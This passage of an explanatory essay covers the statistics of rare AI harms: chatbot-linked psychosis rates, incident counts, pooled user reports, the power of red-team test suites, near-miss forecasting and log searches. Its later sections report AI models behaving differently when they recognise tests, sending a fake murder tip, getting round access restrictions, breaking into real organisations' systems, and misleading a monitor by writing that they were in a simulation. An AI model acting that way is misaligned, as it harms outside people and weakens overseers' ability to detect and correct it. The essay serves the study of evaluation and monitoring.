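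A study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee found a lower rate. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 28 of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026 had psychosis linked to chatbot use, or 1.3 per 10,000. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the Danish count covered several kinds of harm, while the American count covered only psychosis.

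The Vanderbilt team tried to separate patients whose chatbot use was involved in their illness from patients who merely mentioned AI. According to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, three raters read the notes of 73 patients with psychosis. They judged that chatbot use was involved in the illness of 28 patients, that 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and that 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it. A keyword search alone would have more than doubled the count of cases. The raters thought the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the cases, and rarely thought it had set off new ones. Patients in their first episode of psychosis made up 61% of the cases.

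Neither rate measures the risk per chatbot user. Both denominators include patients who never used a chatbot, which makes the risk among users look too low. The numerators also miss cases where the doctor never learned of the chatbot use or didn't write it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks it found "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks that greater awareness among staff, rather than more harm, explains part of the increase in recorded cases over time.

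Growing use can produce a misleading trend too. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases (86%) appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers pointed out that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. But the number of people using ChatGPT also rose steeply. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If use started from zero in December 2022, grew steadily between those dates and then levelled off, about 88% of all ChatGPT use in the study period came after GPT-4o's release, so we would expect about that share of the cases even if the risk per user had stayed the same. GPT-4o may still have been more dangerous than earlier models, but the timing of these 28 cases isn't evidence that it was.

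It is also hard to tell whether the heavy chatbot use or the illness came first. Someone becoming manic may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, but the mania and the chatbot use may appear in the records only once the patient reaches hospital. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. With dated logs, they could check whether a patient's symptoms followed a change in use, much as the rotavirus researchers compared the weeks after a dose with later weeks in the same infants.

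### Counting incidents

Several organisations keep public lists of harms from AI, mostly drawn from news reports. The laws that require companies to report such incidents are narrow and often don't require anyone to publish the reports. Like VAERS, the lists are a form of passive reporting and have no count of the people exposed. What counts as one incident also varies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs one of the largest lists. It recorded the Danish study of 54,000 patients as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The entry's explanation describes the chatbots as a direct cause of harm, but the researchers did not.

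Mengesha and colleagues searched two of these lists for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD list had 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general warnings, one individual incident remained in 2024 and three in 2025. In the other list, the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of people or conversations affected rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries about whole groups, one based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

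Their framework is meant to replace such counts with separate estimates of harm and exposure. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event to count and over what period. When exposure is rising, the problem is "escalating" if harm per exposure is also rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. Two further categories cover falling exposure, and the analyst can decline to classify a problem when the data are too poor.

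For self-harm, exposure means conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers estimated the number of American users of all chatbots each month and applied OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's test results for successive models, they assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The estimated number of conversations with bad responses rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while exposure grew threefold, so they classified the problem as mitigating.

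The conclusion depends almost entirely on those three percentages. The harm and exposure estimates use the same user numbers and the same 0.15%, so these cancel when one is divided by the other, leaving the assumed share of bad responses, which falls from 60% in 2024 to an average of 33% in 2025. That share comes from tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates in such tests do not represent ordinary use.

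Some evidence supports the last step. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses about self-harm in real use fell by 65% after the October update, close to the assumed fall of 60% (from 20% to 8%). But clinicians who compared the October model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers, while the assumptions imply 87% fewer. The table gives rough recalculations under different assumptions.

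| Assumption | Bad share in 2025 | Growth in bad conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues' figures | 33% | 1.7-fold |
| Other chatbots, with a third of users, did not improve | 43% | 2.1-fold |
| All chatbots improved only in October, by 52% | 49% | 2.5-fold |
| No chatbot improved | 60% | 3-fold |

In the first three rows, harm still grows more slowly than use. But the 60% for early 2024 is also a guess, because OpenAI's comparison doesn't include models older than GPT-4o. If those models responded badly half as often, the bad share for all of 2024 would be about 51%. Combined with the third row, that would leave almost no improvement between the two years. Mengesha and colleagues are also cautious, giving the mitigating category a weight of only 59% after allowing for rough uncertainties in their estimates.

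The estimate also gives all bad conversations equal weight, so a chatbot that fails to mention a crisis line counts the same as one that encourages a teenager's suicide plan over thousands of messages. Most of the prominent deaths involve teenagers, and many teenagers use companion chatbots designed to agree with them, so their risk could rise while the average falls. Even if chatbots did become safer per conversation, the estimated number of bad conversations still grew by 1.6 million.

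### Pooling reports from users

News reports cover only cases dramatic enough to publish. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose letting users, and perhaps their families, report problems with a particular AI system to one place. The AI company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body would pool the reports and act on patterns in them. VAERS does this for vaccines, but the researchers know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

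Complaints on social media exposed the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025. But the researchers point out that a fault causing undramatic harm to a small group may never attract enough attention there.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) develops a statistical test for finding such a group. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of users. If a group makes up a share p of users, the null hypothesis is that its share of the reports is at most βp, where β is a level of over-representation chosen in advance, such as 2.

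One version of the test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis before each report arrives. The report multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(1 − βp) if it comes from the group

1 − λβp if it does not

where λ is the size of the bet, which the test adjusts according to earlier reports. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching K dollars is at most 1/K. Researchers can therefore check after every report without raising the false-alarm rate, as in the sequential monitoring of vaccines. With 29 groups and a 10% overall limit on false alarms, they raise an alarm for any group whose gambler reaches 290 dollars.

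For example, suppose young men are 10% of the people exposed but send half the reports. With β = 2 and λ fixed at 0.5, each report from a young man multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each report from someone else multiplies it by 0.9. The gambler would typically pass 290 dollars after about 49 reports. Testing one group instead of 29 would lower the target to 10 dollars, which would typically take about 20 reports to reach.

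Dai and colleagues applied the method to myocarditis reports in VAERS, in the order they arrived. Depending on the version of the test and the value of β, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 to 612 reports, in May or early June. CDC presented its assessment on 23 June, so the test might have drawn attention to young men at least two months earlier.

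That comparison makes the test look better than it would have been in early 2021, because the researchers knew from later studies to look at myocarditis. A monitor at the time would have had to choose it from thousands of possible complaints, or test many of them and accept a higher threshold. The version of the test that needed only 34 reports also controls false alarms only approximately when there are few reports. And over-representation alone doesn't show that a vaccine caused the cases. Even without vaccination, the expected rate of myocarditis in men aged 18 to 24 was more than twice the rate in men aged 50 to 64, so the younger men would be over-represented among coincidental cases too.

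The researchers also tried the method on mortgage decisions, where it identified groups already known to face discrimination. They had to assume which rejected applicants would file a report, and used several models to do so.

The method's main weakness is that groups may differ in how readily they report harm. If a group is over-represented by a factor of β, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times the average, its relative risk of harm is at least β/b. For example, a group with 1.75 times its share of reports that is up to 25% more likely to report has at least 1.4 times the average risk. But a group that reports harm twice as readily as other people can appear to suffer twice the harm when its risk is only average. News coverage of teenagers and chatbots could have this effect by prompting more parents to complain. A group with twice the average harm and half the average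 reporting rate would not appear over-represented, however many reports arrived.

The test also can't detect a harm that affects every group equally, because no group would be over-represented. It would probably have missed the April 2025 update for that reason, although the total number of complaints would have revealed the problem. For delusions, a monitor would have to rely on reports from family and friends, because the people affected may be more likely to praise ChatGPT than complain.

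## Testing AI models for rare failures before release

Developers test a new chatbot model offline before releasing it, because users can report faults only after being affected by them. These tests measure ability well. If an old model completes 60% of a set of programming tasks and a new one completes 70%, about 350 tasks per model give 80% power to detect the improvement. Rare failures are much harder to detect. If a model fails dangerously once in a million requests, a test of 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of showing no such failures. But if people send the model 100 million requests a day after release, it will fail dangerously about 100 times daily.

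### How much a clean test proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no harmful answers should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model gives harmful answers at a rate p, and under the other it does so at a lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. If the n prompts in the test are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ under the first hypothesis and (1 − rp)ⁿ under the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

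Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies by Λ the odds that the model has the higher rate. The odds barely change when Λ is near 1 and fall sharply when it is near zero.

AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Getting no harmful answers is 0.07 times as likely if a model's harm rate is 1% as it is if the rate is 0.5%. Someone deciding between those two rates who thought the higher one 30% likely would lower it to 3% after such a result. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 30% to 25%.

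To find how many prompts a developer needs, Kaur sets Λ equal to a target τ and solves for n. For small p, this gives

n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

With r = 0.5, cutting the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) takes 458 clean answers if the harm rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 1 in 1,000, and about 4.6 million if it is 1 in a million.

The right target depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a regulator thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it should insist on a τ of 0.01. That requires 915 clean answers at a harm rate of 1% and about 92,000 at 1 in 10,000.

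The same formula gives the lowest harm rate for which a clean result can meet the target. If N is the largest number of independent prompts a developer can afford, that rate is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 prompts and a target of only halving the odds, the limit is about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that no feasible test of this kind can certify a model as safe from harms rarer than the limit, and that developers should look for other evidence instead of building larger tests.

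The exact limit is debatable, because the 100,000 is an assumption and software can write and score millions of prompts. Detecting a halving of the harm rate is also demanding, and a developer would need only half as many prompts if the acceptable rate were close to zero. But a harm that is ten times rarer still requires ten times as many prompts, and a million realistic prompts that differ in substance are much harder to write than a million that differ only in wording.

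### Eight published tests

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Their power to distinguish a model with a 1% harm rate from one with a 0.5% rate ranged from 15% to 59%. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test. The smallest suite, XSTest, and the largest, SafetyBench, are at the two ends of that range, but neither counts harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely cited sets of harmful requests, have 23% and 19% power.

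Showing that one model's harm rate is low takes far fewer prompts than showing that it is lower than another's. A model with a harm rate of 1% would complete AdvBench without a harmful answer only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of 0.1% would have a clean result 59% of the time. Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks can provide good evidence about common harms, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

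Kaur also finds, correctly, that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result on AdvBench is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. Both results suggest that the true rate is lower, because a model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer does count against the model, raising the probability of the higher rate from 30% to 40%.

All these figures depend on harm rates that Kaur had to assume, because published estimates for the leading models are sparse. Kaur calls the assumed rates "defensible rather than authoritative". A developer rarely knows in advance whether a harm is common enough for its test to detect, but it can still report an upper bound on the harm's rate without assuming one. For example, if a model has no failures on AdvBench, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on its failure rate for prompts of that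 kind.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. In red teaming, people or software try to provoke harmful behaviour, often adapting each prompt to the model's last answer. Suppose a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, which is about as reassuring as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, so its failure is much weaker evidence that the new model is acceptable.

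These success rates are invented, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report real ones. A laboratory could measure the first rate by having the team test a model known to be unsafe. It should count the whole campaign as one trial, even if the team sends hundreds of prompts, because each attempt builds on the last.

### Counting related prompts

The prompts in a fixed test aren't fully independent either. Test writers often start from a limited number of templates and reword them. If a model refuses one request for help with making a poison, it will probably refuse 24 rewordings of it, so the extra refusals add little. The investigators in the Kenyan clinics made a similar allowance for patients of the same clinician. With m prompts in each family and a correlation of ρ between answers within a family, the effective number of prompts is

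n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of just 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. This correction is only approximate for rare events. Under the fuller statistical model that Kaur recommends, an AI model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 77% chance of producing no harmful responses in the test, compared with 59% if the prompts were independent.

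Repeated answers to the same prompt are also correlated. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts, five times each, and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced at least one answer more harmful than a refusal. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which would be more useful because users receive individual answers. That share could be anywhere from 0.2%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful answer, to 1.2%, if each produced five.

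A large test suite may contain only a few independent tests. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would take extreme actions, such as attempting murder or framing someone for financial crimes. According to a passage of its report quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the suite consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios. In all three, the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Anthropic left the full results out of the report because it did not trust them to reflect how the model would act in a real situation of that kind.

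### When tests differ from real use

Testing a model on even thousands of independent prompts reveals little about how it will respond to requests of a different kind. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 requests that people had sent to chatbots. The test prompts scored about 0.18 for textual similarity with one another but only 0.06 with the real requests. Some difference is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help committing crimes. The test prompts may resemble real attacks much more closely, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

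Developers who apply a clean test result to real use are assuming that the test covers the situations in which the model fails. Just as a drug trial can't reveal a harm confined to patients it excludes, a million clean answers to short questions provide little information about how a model behaves when it works alone for ten hours with internet access.

Tests can also mislead because the model behaves differently when it recognises one. The Decoder, a news site, describes a study by researchers from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and Apollo Research in which several language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were good at telling tests from real tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real cases, but recognises 90% of test cases and behaves perfectly in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 10,000. A test of 3,000 cases has a 26% chance of finding at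 least one failure, rather than the 95% chance it would have if the model behaved normally. If the model recognised every test case, no number of them would reveal a failure.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Kaur's formulas for fixed tests use only whether each answer was harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability of a harmful answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse the same request 999 times and comply once. A developer who tries the prompt once will probably record a refusal and not learn that the model sometimes complies.

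Jones and colleagues call this probability the prompt's elicitation probability. Much of the danger after release comes from the few prompts for which it is highest, so they study how the top of the range rises as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

and estimate C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

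For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a probability above 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Making n ten times as large shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts the same reduction for each further tenfold increase. So 1 prompt in 10,000 should exceed about 0.2%, and 1 in 100,000 should exceed about 1.7%. The developer should therefore expect 100,000 prompts to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts, even though a test that tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

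Jones's team tried this on two Claude models and their base versions, which had not been trained as assistants. They had another model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000.

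The average error across all the forecasts was about 50-fold, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten. Even a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can be useful if the alternative is a test that finds no failures, a result consistent with a risk of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

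The method relies on two assumptions that a developer can't fully check before release. The first is that the test prompts are a fair sample of the prompts people will send, which may stop being true as people find new uses or attackers learn from their failures. The second is that the curve keeps its shape well beyond the ten prompts used to fit it. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, but going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million requests a day means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

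Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so in most of the experiments the team used a surrogate endpoint for useful instructions: the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. The approach is still promising because near misses, like Waymo's illegal passes of school buses, are much more common than the harms they can lead to. But it can't predict a failure that none of the test prompts comes close to triggering.

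### What Anthropic found in its logs

Developers can also search the records of what their models have done. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that had recognised its test scenarios, invent tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders and submitted a form suggesting that it might know something about one of them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

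The false tip did little damage because the site had marked it as spam. For the same reason, the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Passive reporting would have missed it, since the people affected had nothing to report. A 72-day delay could matter far more in a widely used product, where the one-in-a-million failure from the start of this section would occur about 7,200 times in that period.

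Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It turned off internet access for all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

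An earlier search for more serious incidents missed one. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in six of them (Willison, 2026). In four of the six runs, the models attacked the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In September, Anthropic explained that the search had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, which happened in January but was found only in August.

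Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to show how many incidents the search would miss. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like, which may have made them easier to find than unknown incidents.

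One of Anthropic's regular monitors would probably have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor, also an AI model, treated the activity as permitted and flagged only about 1% of the actions. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and ran the monitor again, the monitor flagged about half. Developers could look for such weaknesses in advance by planting known failures in their logs and counting how many the monitor finds.

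A search also depends on what the developer has recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the blocking and logging of dangerous requests in about 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic would have had to search the raw transcripts to find any misuse.

Logs provide much more statistical power than a pre-release test for detecting behaviour that a monitor can recognise. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, found clear dishonesty in fewer than 2 in a million outputs. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above 2 in a million takes at least 1.5 million observations.

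But the failures behind the break-ins were common in at least one setting. Anthropic's audits before release missed them because it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the rules. When it later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem.

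The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also saw frequent failures when it gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without its usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In Anthropic's own review, the figure was 6 in 141,006. The two rates cover different models and conditions, but they show how much a failure rate can depend on the situation. Millions more prompts of the kinds Anthropic was already using might not have exposed the problem. A few runs in the right situation would have, but Anthropic knew to create that situation only because the break-ins had already happened.
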